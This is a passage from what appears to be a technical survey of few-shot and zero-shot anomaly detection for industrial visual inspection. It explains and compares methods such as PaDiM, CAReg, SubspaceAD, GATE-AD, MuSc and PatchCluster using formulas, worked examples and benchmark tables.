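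PaDiM's results with few images are erratic, as one might expect from such a poorly determined model. Its AUROC for metal nuts was 53.5% with two images, 87.9% with four and 66.8% with eight, even when averaged over ten choices of images. Reducing the number of components does not solve the problem. OrthoAD, a version of PaDiM that projects each feature onto 100 components, still has no data in 97 of those 100 directions when fitted to four images, and it scored 77.6% on MVTec AD in that setting.

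### Aligning the images before fitting

If products lie at different angles, some of the variation at each position comes from misalignment. Registration removes this variation by aligning the images before fitting the Gaussians. Huang and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 with RegAD and extended it in 2024 with CAReg, short for category-agnostic registration. "Category-agnostic" means that one network, trained on other products, works on every new product without further training.

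1. Collect normal images of other products. The method needs no defective images.
2. Pass them through the first three blocks of an ImageNet network. After each block, a small network predicts an affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, scale or shear, and applies it to the grid of features.
3. Train the network so that different images of the same product have similar features at each position.
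4. For a new product, pass its k normal images and some altered copies through the trained network. Fit PaDiM's Gaussians, or another description of normality, to the results.
5. Score the test image's features, then reverse the transformations to show where a defect lies in the original image.

Step 3 compares a training image A with a set B of other images of the same product. An encoder turns the features into z, and a further small network, the predictor, turns z into p. With cos for cosine similarity, averaged over positions, the training loss is

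$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(p_A, z_B) + \cos(p_B, z_A)\big]$$

Training treats the z terms as constants when it updates the network, which discourages a useless solution in which every image has the same features. In RegAD, B is a single image, while CAReg averages the features of several images.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on MVTec AD and on MPDD, a dataset of six kinds of metal parts in varying positions, orientations and lighting. For each test product, they trained the network on the other products in the same dataset. The table gives image AUROC in per cent.

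| Method | MVTec AD, 2 images | 4 images | 8 images | MPDD, 2 images | 4 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM | 74.7 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 49.6 | 53.7 | 55.5 |
| RegAD | 85.7 | 88.2 | 91.2 | 63.4 | 68.3 | 71.9 |
| CAReg with PaDiM | 85.5 | 89.2 | 91.2 | 64.8 | 67.8 | 72.5 |
| PatchCore | 85.8 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 58.5 | 64.5 | 69.9 |
| CAReg with PatchCore | 90.2 | 93.7 | 95.1 | 67.3 | 72.4 | 77.3 |

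Registration improves PaDiM much more on MPDD, where positional stationarity fails badly, than on MVTec AD, where most of the gain comes from the altered copies. With four images on MVTec AD, adding grey, flipped, rotated and shifted copies raised PaDiM from 78.0% to 84.9%, and registration raised it further to 88.2%. On MPDD, PaDiM started close to chance at 53.7%. The copies raised it only to 54.2%, and registration then added 14.6 points. This fits the datasets, since most MVTec AD products already lie near the centre of the picture.

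Altered copies help PaDiM partly because each can add a direction to the covariance matrix. CAReg avoids unsuitable alterations by fitting Gaussians with and without each type, measuring how far apart they are, and dropping the types that change the fit more than average.

Registration also improved PatchCore by 4.9 points on MVTec AD with four images. PatchCore does not need aligned images, so alignment is probably not the only benefit. Training on other products may improve the features, and altered copies enlarge PatchCore's bank. The training products need not come from the same dataset, since training on MPDD instead of MVTec AD lowered PaDiM's result on MVTec AD by only 2.0 points with four images.

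An affine transformation moves the whole grid of features at once, so it cannot align several objects that lie at different angles. Even a single object can be difficult. With four images of screws, CAReg combined with PaDiM reached only 59.3%, compared with 51.4% for PaDiM alone.

### SubspaceAD

Lendering and colleagues don't need aligned images because they fit one model to patches from every position. One image at their resolution gives 2,304 patches, and adding 30 rotated copies brings the total to 71,424. Each patch's feature vector has 1,536 components, so a covariance matrix estimated from all the patches no longer has the rank problem, although the patches still come from a single photograph.

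Their model is a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the patches vary most. The method assumes that normal patches lie close to a flat subspace spanned by these directions and that defects stick out of it. The variances along the D directions are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D. SubspaceAD keeps the smallest number r of directions that together account for 99% of the total variance, and places them in the columns of a matrix C. Each test patch x then has a projection onto the subspace and a score equal to its squared distance from that projection:

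$$\hat{x} = \mu + CC^{\top}(x-\mu), \qquad a(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

The difference x − x̂, called the residual, corresponds to r in PaDiM's score formula, but SubspaceAD estimates the subspace from thousands of patches and ignores deviations within it. The image score is the mean of the highest 1% of patch scores, as in AnomalyDINO.

For example, suppose the normal patches are (0, 0, 1), (12, 16, 1), (6, 8, 0.5) and (6, 8, 1.5). Their mean is (6, 8, 1). The direction c = (0.6, 0.8, 0) accounts for 99.75% of their variance, so SubspaceAD keeps only c.

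For the test patch (9, 12, 3), the deviation from the mean is (3, 4, 2). Its component along c is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the projection is (6, 8, 1) + 5c = (9, 12, 1). The residual is (0, 0, 2), and the score is 4. The table compares this patch with two others.

| Test patch | Projection | SubspaceAD score | Distance to nearest normal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 12, 3) | (9, 12, 1) | 4 | 5.2 |
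| (15, 20, 1) | (15, 20, 1) | 0 | 5 |
| (60, 80, 1) | (60, 80, 1) | 0 | 80 |

A memory bank hardly distinguishes the first two patches, but SubspaceAD gives the second a score of 0 because it continues a pattern in the normal patches. This is useful if c represents brightness and the second patch shows a slightly brighter rim. The third patch also scores 0, although it is far from anything in the normal images, so SubspaceAD would miss a defect such as a burn that changes brightness drastically.

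The method did better than AnomalyDINO at every number of images from one to four. Its AUROC on MVTec AD was 97.1% with one image and 98.0% with four, a lead of half a point or less. On VisA it scored 93.2% and 94.7%, 5.8 and 2.1 points ahead. With full training sets, it reached 99.2% on MVTec AD, slightly behind AnomalyDINO, and 98.2% on VisA, slightly ahead.

The two methods differ in their image features as well as in the model. SubspaceAD uses the largest DINOv2 encoder, which has 1.1 billion parameters, while AnomalyDINO uses the smallest by default. SubspaceAD also averages features from seven middle layers. With four images, using only the last layer lowered its AUROC on VisA from 94.1% to 89.3%, a drop larger than its lead over AnomalyDINO.

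*GATE-AD* (Psiris, Panagakis and colleagues, 2026) retested SubspaceAD with a smaller encoder from the newer DINOv3 family. SubspaceAD scored 96.0% on MVTec AD with two images and 96.5% with four, down from 97.5% and 98.0% originally. Lendering and colleagues had also found DINOv3 slightly worse for their method, even in its largest version. The published lead therefore depends partly on the encoder.

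### How much variation a model should accept

SubspaceAD shows that a model can fail to detect defects if it accepts too much variation. Keeping 95% of the variance worked almost as well as keeping 99%, but keeping all of it lowered one-shot AUROC on MVTec AD from 98.1% to 45.6%. A subspace that includes every direction fills the whole feature space, so every patch equals its own projection, and only rounding errors distinguish defective patches from normal ones.

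Rotated copies can also make a model accept defects, as they can with a memory bank. Lendering and colleagues left them out for MVTec AD's transistors because a transistor at the wrong angle counts as defective. Including them lowered one-shot AUROC for transistors from 96.6% to 89.1%.

A model shared across positions, like a pooled patch bank, ignores where each patch belongs. When a transistor is missing, the exposed circuit board can look like normal background. SubspaceAD also fails on the swapped wires in MVTec AD's cables. PaDiM could detect such errors because it fits a separate Gaussian at each position, but a few images are not enough to estimate the normal variation there well. In Huang and colleagues' test with four images, PaDiM scored 58.9% on cables and PatchCore scored 88.9%.

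Even with a shared subspace, accuracy still depends on which images the engineer chooses. With one normal image, SubspaceAD's AUROC on MVTec AD's capsules averaged 88.1%, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points over five choices of image. On the second macaroni set in VisA, it averaged 80.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Lendering and colleagues attribute the macaroni set's difficulty to wide variation among good products and to background marks that resemble defects.

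### Generative models trained on one image

PaDiM and SubspaceAD describe normal patches with means and covariances. A neural network can learn more complicated patterns, and SinGAN, a 2019 image generator, showed that one can be trained on a single photograph. SinGAN consists of a series of generative adversarial networks (GANs), each working at a different resolution. In each GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell their patches from those of the photograph, which serve as the training examples.

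Sheynin, Benaim and Wolf (2021), in *A Hierarchical Transformation-Discriminating Generative Model for Few Shot Anomaly Detection*, adapted this design for one to ten images. They transform each image with 54 combinations of flips, shifts, rotations and colour removal. The discriminator must label each patch as generated or, if it is real, identify which combination was applied to it. Each patch measures 11 × 11 pixels, so it covers a large part of the scene at low resolution and a small detail at high resolution. When there are several normal images, the generator also receives the index of the image to imitate.

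At test time, the method applies the same transformations T₁, …, T_M to the new image and checks how confidently the discriminator recognises them. Let D_n(·)_{p,i} be the probability that the discriminator at resolution n assigns to transformation i for patch p, after removing the "generated" label. The score is

$$S(x) = \sum_{n}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{p} D_n\big(T_i(x_n)\big)_{p,i}$$

where x_n is the image at resolution n. Here a low score indicates an anomaly, because the discriminator has learned to recognise transformations only on normal patches. For local defects, the method uses only the 5% of patches with the lowest values.

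Sheynin and colleagues tested the method on whole-image recognition with CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With one class as normal and the rest as anomalous, AUROC was 64.9% with one normal image and 67.5% with five. With one normal image, AUROC fell to 60.7% without the generator, to 59.1% without the task of identifying transformations, and to about 57% with a single resolution. On photographs of Paris landmarks, AUROC rose from 66.6% with one image to 79.8% with five, since one photograph shows a building from only one side.

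The method beat its competitors in 2021, but its inspection results are weak by later standards. Huang and colleagues measured 71.2% on MVTec AD with two images, 72.7% with four and 75.2% with eight, well below PatchCore. The method has no pretrained encoder, so it learns all its features from the few images. It also shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels, which can erase a fine scratch. Training is also slow, and a version with extra pretraining took 26 minutes on average to adapt to a new product, compared with 4.5 seconds for CAReg with PaDiM.

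This approach works better on surfaces with a uniform texture. In *A One-Shot Texture-Perceiving Generative Adversarial Network for Unsupervised Surface Inspection*, Gu, Zhang and Wang (2021) trained a similar series of GANs on one normal image of wood or road surface. They gave the discriminator eight extra maps, each fading from 1 to 0 in a different direction, to make it more sensitive to local changes in texture. They computed the defect map by averaging an entropy measure of the discriminator's output over all resolutions.

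Gu and colleagues measured intersection over union, the area that the flagged region and the true defect share, divided by the area they cover together. Their method reached 59.8% on wood and 57.0% on road cracks. The best of three competitors reached 47.4% and 48.7%, although two of them had trained on images of defects. These results suggest that one image of a texture is enough to train a useful network. However, the comparison included no memory bank with a modern encoder, so it does not show that training from scratch is better than using pretrained features.

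### GATE-AD

GATE-AD, the method of Psiris and colleagues, combines a trained network with a frozen DINOv2 or DINOv3 encoder. It assumes that a normal patch is predictable from its surroundings, while a scratch or crack breaks the pattern. The network links each patch to its eight neighbours on the grid and computes a weighted combination of their features. With hⱼ for the features of neighbour j, one layer computes

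$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big)$$

where W is a learned matrix, σ a fixed nonlinear function and αᵢⱼ a weight that depends on the features of both patches. The weights for each patch add up to one. After three such layers, the prediction for a patch can draw on a window of 7 × 7 patches.

During training on the normal images, the method hides 20% of the patches and has the network predict them from the others. It also drops some of the weights at random, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one neighbour. The prediction and the encoder's original feature each pass through a small learned network into a shared space with 256 components. If z̃ᵢ and zᵢ are the results, the training loss averages the following error over the hidden patches, and the same error later serves as the anomaly score of every patch:

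$$a_i = \big(1-\cos(z_i, \tilde{z}_i)\big)^2$$

In a comparison where all retested methods used the same encoder, GATE-AD had the highest image AUROC in 10 of 12 settings (three datasets, each tested with four different numbers of normal images). With one normal image, it scored 97.1% on MVTec AD, 93.5% on VisA and 70.7% on MPDD.

Psiris and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using settings chosen separately for each dataset. The results, again image AUROC in per cent, show how easily a trained model can fail when it has little data.

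| Variant | MVTec AD, 1 image | VisA, 1 image | MPDD, 1 image | MVTec AD, 8 images | VisA, 8 images | MPDD, 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, no training | 96.2 | 87.4 | 78.0 | 98.3 | 93.0 | 86.0 |
| Full GATE-AD | 97.7 | 93.5 | 84.2 | 98.2 | 95.2 | 87.8 |
| No hidden patches or dropped weights | 96.0 | 91.1 | 81.2 | 97.3 | 94.5 | 87.3 |
| No shared space | 94.1 | 80.5 | 55.7 | 95.8 | 90.5 | 64.5 |
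| Standard masked autoencoder | 66.6 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 72.2 | 62.3 | 46.4 |

A standard masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden features directly, does little better than chance on VisA with one image and no better than chance on MPDD. Even with the neighbour network, predicting the encoder's full features instead of working in the shared space gives worse results than nearest-neighbour search without training. The full method does better on all three datasets with one image, and on VisA and MPDD but not MVTec AD with eight. A trained model can therefore help even with a single image if its design strongly limits what it can learn.

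The settings matter as much as the model. With one image, GATE-AD scored 84.2% on MPDD with settings chosen for that dataset and 70.7% with the settings used in the common comparison. Nearest-neighbour search scored 78.0% with the chosen settings, higher than GATE-AD's score in the common comparison. A factory with one good image and no defective ones has no comparable way to choose its settings.

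## Using the test image, or the other test images, as the reference

All the detectors described so far compare a new image with photographs taken during set-up. If a technician has since replaced the lamp, or the product lies at another angle, a good surface may have no match in those photographs. But a single image of a leather sheet shows every patch under the same lamp and with the grain running in the same direction, so the undamaged leather around a scratch can be a better reference than an earlier photograph of a perfect sheet.

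Using the test image as its own reference works only if the surface is self-similar, with near-copies of each normal patch. (Khawaled and Zeevi (2019), in *On the Self-Similarity of Natural Stochastic Textures*, use the term differently, for textures whose statistics stay the same from one scale to the next, and describe such textures as non-stationary.) A bottle has few near-copies of its own patches, but its rim resembles the rims of the other bottles on the line that day, so some methods use a batch of unlabelled test images as the reference.

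### Subtracting everything that repeats

The idea is older than the encoders of the previous sections. In 2007, Boiman and Irani published a method for finding irregularities in images and video. It matches each region with other regions of the same image or video, allowing some deformation, and estimates how probable that deformation is. It treats a region as irregular if the match needs an improbable deformation.

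Ehret, Davy and colleagues (2019), in *How to Reduce Anomaly Detection in Images to Anomaly Detection in Noise*, argue that most images are self-similar, but that earlier methods had no rigorous way to decide when a patch was different enough to count as an anomaly. They therefore remove everything that repeats in the image. This should leave only noise and any anomalies, and noise is much easier to model than textures like leather or brick.

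1. For each patch P of 8 × 8 pixels, find the 16 most similar patches P₁, …, P₁₆ anywhere in the image except in a square around P.
2. Reconstruct P as a weighted average of these patches, with more weight on the closest matches:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i P_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert P-P_i\rVert^2}{h^2}\right)$$

3. Average the overlapping reconstructions at each pixel and take the difference from the original image. This difference is the residual.
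4. Transform the residual so that its values approximately follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
5. Smooth the residual with small discs, to pick up spots of different sizes, and flag values that would be very unlikely in pure noise.

The procedure runs at four resolutions. It can use raw colours or features from a network trained on ImageNet, and it can also find matches in a separate reference image.

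Steps 1 to 3 come from image denoising, where programs usually search for matches close to the patch. Ehret and colleagues exclude the area around the patch because parts of a defect often resemble each other. A local search would reconstruct a stain from other parts of the same stain and remove it from the residual. The exclusion doesn't help if the same stain appears twice, since the method treats anything that repeats as normal.

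### The a contrario rule

The residual contains a huge number of values, and some will be large by chance. A contrario detection sets the threshold by asking how many values this extreme pure noise would produce. For a residual value x, it computes the number of false alarms

$$\mathrm{NFA}(x) = N \cdot P\big(|X| \ge |x|\big)$$

where N is the number of tests and X follows the noise model. It flags the value if NFA(x) ≤ ε.

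Under the noise model, each of the N tests has a probability of ε/N of passing this threshold, so the expected number of false detections per image is ε. This holds even if neighbouring pixels are correlated, because expectations add whether or not the tests are independent. Ehret and colleagues set ε = 0.01. The probability of at least one false detection cannot exceed the expected number, so if the noise model is right, at most 1% of normal images will have a false detection.

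For a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels, the four resolutions have 348,160 pixels in total. With three colour channels and two disc sizes, N is about 2.1 million. A value passes the threshold if its tail probability is below 4.8 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to about 5.9 standard deviations. For a single test at the 1% level, the threshold would be 2.6 standard deviations.

The rule controls false alarms per image, which is what a production line needs, without using held-out normal images to set the threshold. But the guarantee depends entirely on the noise model. Ehret and colleagues warn that the residual may not be stationary. If half of an image shows a high-contrast texture and the other half a smooth one, the residual will vary more in the high-contrast half, and a global estimate of its variance will be too high for the smooth half. If the standard deviations are 3 and 1, and the method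 divides by the overall value of about 2.2, a mark in the smooth half would have to stand out by about 13 local standard deviations to be detected.

The experiments covered only a few images. The method found a tumour in a mammogram with an NFA of 10⁻¹², compared with 0.15 for an earlier a contrario method that did not subtract repeated content. It also found the planted anomalies in a set of synthetic images, although the versions that used network features produced some weak false detections as well. The experiments did not include hundreds of good products, so it is unclear how often the 1% limit would hold on a factory line.

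### Why one photograph of a grid is not enough

*Zero-shot versus Many-shot* (Aota, Teh and Okatani, 2023) contains the clearest case in which a test image is a better reference than a normal example. Aota et al. ran PatchCore, the standard memory-bank detector, on the five textures of MVTec AD with different numbers of normal images. The last column of the table shows their own method, which uses no normal images. All figures are image AUROC in per cent.

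| Texture | PatchCore, 1 image | 5 images | 10 images | 100 images | All images | Aota and colleagues, no normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 52.3 | 69.5 | 82.7 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Wood | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| Tile | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Carpet | 98.6 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Leather | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
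| Average | 89.5 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

With one normal image, PatchCore performs almost at chance on the grid. The grid is anisotropic (its pattern has a direction), and its photographs show it at different angles. A normal grid at a new angle has features unlike any in the memory bank, so every patch looks anomalous. Leather and tile have little or no direction. Carpet has one, but it is the same in all the carpet photographs, so a single image is enough.

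A simple calculation shows why so many images are needed. Suppose that a grid looks the same after half a turn, that its angle is random, and that a useful match must lie within 5 degrees of the test image. The chance of a match is then 6% with one normal image, 25% with five, 44% with ten and 99.7% with a hundred. The 5-degree limit is an assumption, but the calculation reproduces the slow rise in the table.

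Aligning the images helps only partly. RegAD, which learns to register images, scored 84.0% on the grid with two images and 91.5% with eight. Another remedy, which this comparison did not include, is to use rotated copies of the normal image, as AnomalyDINO does.

### Detecting breaks in a uniform texture

Aota and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each patch with other patches of the same image. They resize the image to 320 × 320 pixels and take features from a middle layer of an ImageNet network, which gives a 40 × 40 grid of 1,600 vectors. Each vector has 512 components and is averaged over a 3 × 3 window. The anomaly score of a patch with feature z is its mean distance to the K = 400 nearest of these 1,600 features:

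$$a(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{N}_K(z)} \lVert z-m\rVert$$

Here 𝒩_K(z) is the set of nearest features. The method then enlarges and smooths the score map. It also cuts off the map's edges, because the network pads images with zeros, which makes patches near the border look unusual. The image score is the highest value that remains.

The method reached an average AUROC of 99.6% without any normal images, compared with 98.8% for PatchCore with all of them. Its advantage over few-shot PatchCore comes mostly from the grid texture. On the other four textures, the method averaged 99.5% and PatchCore with one normal image averaged 98.8%.

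To test the explanation on more textures, Aota and colleagues built a dataset called DTD-Synthetic. They cut squares out of photographs of twelve textures at random positions and angles, and drew artificial defects on some of them. With up to five normal images, PatchCore stayed below 80% on three of the four textures with a strictly regular, directional pattern. It did well with very few images on textures without a clear direction, and reached 100% on one of them with a single image. The new method averaged 98.9% over all twelve textures, compared with 98.0% for PatchCore with a hundred images. Since normal images of the same texture differ only in orientation and position, this is good evidence that orientation causes the problem.

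The results also held on two other datasets. On seven fabrics from the Aitex dataset, the method averaged 98.0%, while PatchCore averaged 94.0% with one image and 96.1% with five. On seven artificial textures from DAGM2007, the method averaged 95.1%, while PatchCore averaged 90.0% with a hundred images.

### Checking whether a texture is uniform enough

The method fails on products that are not uniform. Its AUROC was very low on all ten objects in MVTec AD. Aota and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs one clean image I. Run the method on it and take the highest anomaly score:

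$$\alpha(I) = \max_{u}\, \bar{a}_u$$

where ā_u is the smoothed score at pixel u. If even a perfect sample contains patches that look unusual, α(I) will be large and the method is unsuitable. A close-up of a regular pattern can also fail, because the pattern repeats only a few times within the picture.

Across MVTec AD and other textures, α(I) correlated fairly strongly with accuracy, and AUROC was close to 100% wherever α(I) was below 1.5. Aota and colleagues chose the 1.5 cut-off after seeing these results, so the other datasets are a better test of it. All seven Aitex fabrics passed, and the lowest AUROC among them was 93.9%. Seven of the ten DAGM2007 textures passed, six of them with values near 1.5, but one of the seven had an AUROC of only 79.4%. The check rules out clearly unsuitable products but doesn't guarantee good results on the rest.

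Brightness affects both the check and the anomaly scores. In a network without bias terms, scaling the input by a constant scales every feature, and therefore every distance, equally. A defect would then score half as high under a lamp half as bright. The method avoids matching patches across different lighting conditions, but a fixed alarm threshold can still fail when the light changes.

### When a large defect hides

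The reference in this method includes the defect itself, so a large defect can supply its own near-copies. Suppose an image has only two kinds of patch, with no distance between patches of the same kind and a distance D between a normal and a defective patch. Let m of the 1,600 patches be defective, and count each patch among its own neighbours. A defective patch finds m neighbours at distance 0 and must fill any remaining places with normal patches, so its score is

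$$a_{\text{defect}} = D \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{m}{K}\right)$$

The score of a normal patch follows the same formula with 1,600 − m in place of m. With K = 400, this gives the following values.

| Share of image that is defective | Defective patches | Score of a defective patch | Score of a normal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 0.96 D | 0 |
| 12.5% | 200 | 0.5 D | 0 |
| 25% | 400 | 0 | 0 |
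| 50% | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 87.5% | 1,400 | 0 | 0.5 D |
| 99% | 1,584 | 0 | 0.96 D |

A uniform defect goes undetected once it covers a quarter of the image. Above three quarters, the image score rises again, but only because the remaining normal patches look unusual, so the map marks the normal area as defective. Aota and colleagues state that their method still classifies an image correctly when defects dominate it, since the image is no longer homogeneous. In this simple model, that is true only above 75%, and detection fails again at 100%, because a fully discoloured sheet looks uniform.

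Real defects are easier to detect than the model predicts. Few are as uniform as the surrounding texture, and patches that straddle a defect's edge belong to neither group, so they may score high. A larger K would also let the method find larger defects. However, a normal feature of the texture needs about K near-copies to get a low score, so raising K makes the method more likely to flag uncommon but harmless patterns.

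### Locating the defect by sorting

Averaging features over a window blurs the outline of a defect. *High-Fidelity Zero-Shot Texture Anomaly Localization Using Feature Correspondence Analysis* (Ardelean and Weyrich, 2024) compares the individual values in a window instead. Suppose one feature component has the values 2, 3 and 9 at the three pixels of a small patch, while typical values for the texture are 2, 3 and 4. The averages, 4.7 for the patch and 3 for the reference, show that the patch is abnormal but not which pixel is.

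Feature Correspondence Analysis sorts both lists and pairs values of the same rank, so 2 is paired with 2, 3 with 3 and 9 with 4. The errors are 0, 0 and 5, so only one pixel has an error. Sorting also reveals differences that averages miss. For example, a patch with values 0, 3 and 6 has the same average as the reference, but its errors are 2, 0 and 2. The mean of the errors is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of values, a standard measure of how far one distribution must move to become the other.

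The full method does this for each of 512 feature components and adds up the errors. Each pixel of the feature map belongs to many overlapping patches, 81 if a patch measures 9 × 9, and its error depends on which other values are in the patch. The anomaly score combines all of them. If M(u; P_v) is the error of position u within the patch centred on v, then

$$S(u) = \sum_{v \in P_u} G(v-u)\, M(u; P_v)$$

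where G gives more weight to patches centred close to u. The published version also smooths the errors slightly before adding them. The reference comes from the image itself. The method sorts the values in every patch and takes the median at each rank, so a defect that affects a minority of patches has little influence.

This approach originated in computer graphics. Moritz and colleagues (2017) wanted to turn photographs of textures into tiles that repeat without visible seams. They measured how stationary a texture is by comparing the colour or filter statistics of its patches with one another. Ardelean and Weyrich show that this measure can be split into contributions from individual locations, which together form an anomaly map. An anomaly is then a location that lowers the texture's spatial stationarity. The method of Aota and colleagues fits the same framework because it compares patch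 averages and takes the nearest other patches as references.

On MVTec AD's textures, Feature Correspondence Analysis raised AU-PRO at the 30% limit from 93.8% to 97.2%. About half of this gain came from working at full resolution, since the score at 320 × 320 pixels was 95.5%. It is also much faster on large images, taking 1.07 seconds on a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image compared with 199 seconds for the earlier method. Image AUROC, which measures how well a method detects whether an image contains a defect, did not improve (99.6% compared with 99.7%).

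The choice of reference matters more than sorting. Replacing sorting with a comparison of histograms lowered AU-PRO by 1.8 points, but using the mean of all patches instead of the median lowered it by 27.6. Untrained network weights had a similar effect. Relying on a single median patch is also the method's main weakness. If a fabric has a pattern larger than the patch, its normal patches fall into several groups, and one median cannot describe them all. On two woven fabrics at low resolution, AU-PRO was 73.5% with the median and 86.2% when each patch was compared with its own nearest patches. Ardelean and Weyrich also show a tile image where the method fails to mark cracks that cover most of the picture.

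### Predicting a patch from its neighbours

Yao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Global-Regularized Neighborhood Regression for Efficient Zero-Shot Texture Anomaly Detection*, combine two references from the same image: the eight patches around the test patch, and the 40 most typical patches, meaning those with the smallest total distance to all other patches in the image.

The method predicts the test feature q as a weighted combination of its neighbours. If the only aim were to match q, the neighbours might reproduce a defect too well, so the method also requires the prediction to be close to the typical patches g₁, …, g₄₀. With the neighbours' features as the rows of a matrix S, it chooses the weights w that minimise

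$$\lVert q-wS\rVert^2 + \eta\sum_{n=1}^{40}\lVert wS-g_n\rVert^2$$

and uses the squared difference between q and the prediction as the anomaly score.

The formula has a simple solution. Let ḡ be the mean of the typical patches and Π the projection onto the space that the eight neighbours span. The prediction is then

$$\hat{q} = \Pi\left(\frac{q+40\eta\,\bar{g}}{1+40\eta}\right)$$

Yao and colleagues set η = 5, so q has a weight of 1/201 and the typical patch a weight of 200/201. In effect, the method builds the typical texture from the features of the patch's neighbours and compares q with the result. This may explain why, unlike the method of Ehret and colleagues, it does not need to exclude the area around the patch. Even if all eight neighbours belong to the defect, the method uses them to imitate the typical texture, not the defect.

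The method averaged an image AUROC of 95.8% over the five MVTec AD textures, a set of road surfaces and a set of railway tracks. PatchCore averaged 89.1% with four normal images and 96.5% with full training sets. Much of the difference from four-image PatchCore again comes from the grid, where the method scored 99.5% and four-image PatchCore scored 63.0%.

The method did worse on less uniform surfaces. On the tracks, where lighting and surface vary, it scored 86.3%, compared with 89.4% for four-image PatchCore. Yao and colleagues also collected images of four printed patterns, some with text. Pixel-level AUROC was between 90.5% and 97.3% on three of them but only 76.5% on the fourth. Because the method looks for breaks in uniformity, it may well mistake printed text for defects.

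### Comparing the images in a batch

Bottles and circuit boards need a reference that shows the same part of another product. In *MuSc* (short for mutual scoring), Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) take it from the other test images, without knowing which are normal. They argue that most of a defective product is still normal. Normal pixels make up 97.3% of MVTec AD's test images and 99.5% of VisA's, even though most of the MVTec AD images contain a defect. They also expect defects to differ, even within a single type.

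For a patch with feature z in one image, the method finds its nearest patch in each other image I_j:

$$a_j(z) = \min_{m \in I_j}\lVert z-m\rVert$$

It sorts these distances and averages the K smallest:

$$a(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} a_{(t)}(z)$$

K is a fixed percentage of the images because averaging over all of them would penalise normal variation. If the line carries bottles in two shades of green, for example, a dark bottle should be compared mainly with other dark bottles. The method repeats the calculation for features from four depths of a CLIP encoder and for averaging windows of 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 patches, then takes the mean. Small windows suit small defects, while larger ones cover large defects more fully.

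An image's score is its highest patch score, so a harmless speck can raise it. MuSc corrects for this by averaging each image's score with the scores of the images most similar to it overall. In one example, a normal image with some specks scored 0.129 and a nearly identical clean one scored 0.079. Averaging just these two would lower the first score to 0.104. Averaging could also hide a tiny chip in a bottle, because the chipped bottle looks almost identical to a good one. Li and colleagues found that using too many similar images can reduce accuracy, so they limit the number.

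MuSc reached an image AUROC of 97.8% on MVTec AD and 92.8% on VisA, about the level that AnomalyDINO reaches with four normal images per product. However, MuSc used far more images than AnomalyDINO's four, though nobody had checked that they were normal. MVTec AD has 115 test images per product on average. MuSc also uses a much larger encoder than AnomalyDINO's default.

Using a batch also delays results, because the system cannot judge the first bottle until others have arrived. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size. *A Synergy Scoring Filter for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Noisy Data* (2025) reports that MuSc takes more than 100 milliseconds per image on a consumer graphics card. That paper uses a simplified version of MuSc, with one matrix multiplication per small batch, to filter defective images out of training data.

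Other successors apply the same rule to different kinds of data. *MuSc-V2* (2025) combines photographs with 3D measurements of the product's surface. *Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* (2026) compares small regions of medical scans from different patients and again averages the K smallest distances.

### Blind anomaly detection

*That's BAD* (Zhang, Suganuma and Okatani, 2023) had already studied the same problem under the name blind anomaly detection. Its method, PatchCluster, puts the patches of all the unlabelled images into one memory bank and scores each patch by its mean distance to its K nearest neighbours. With K = 1, this is PatchCore with a memory bank that may include anomalous patches.

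They tested it on MVTec AD with two mixtures of images, the test set alone and the test set plus the normal training images. The table gives image AUROC in per cent for the full bank.

| Images in the bank | Normal and defective images per product | Defective pixels | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test sets | 273 and 83 | 1.1% | 82.9 | 92.7 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 96.9 |
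| Test set only | 31 and 83 | 3.3% | 81.0 | 89.8 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 93.9 |

Using only the single nearest neighbour works badly because a defective patch often closely matches another defective patch, perhaps from the same scratch, but rarely matches a hundred of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting K close to the number of images, reasoning that each image of a product contains most kinds of normal patch about once.

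In the most extreme test, with all the normal images removed, PatchCluster still separated defective from normal pixels with an AUROC of 94.3%, using a coreset of a quarter of the patches. This supports the claim that a detector can learn what is normal from defective products, as long as each defect is small.

Averaging over many neighbours worsens detection when the bank contains only normal images. With such a bank, PatchCluster scored 98.3% and PatchCore 99.1%. An engineer should therefore average over many neighbours only if the supposedly normal examples may include anomalies.

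PatchCluster and MuSc also respond differently to a large defect. PatchCluster's bank includes the test image, which has 784 patches at the resolution used. A uniform stain covering 13% of the image has about a hundred patches, enough to fill all the nearest-neighbour places when K = 100. MuSc excludes the test image and takes only one distance from each of the others, so a stain on a single product cannot escape detection this way, whatever its size. Zhang and colleagues do report weaker results on products with large defects, such as the transistor.

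### Repeated defects

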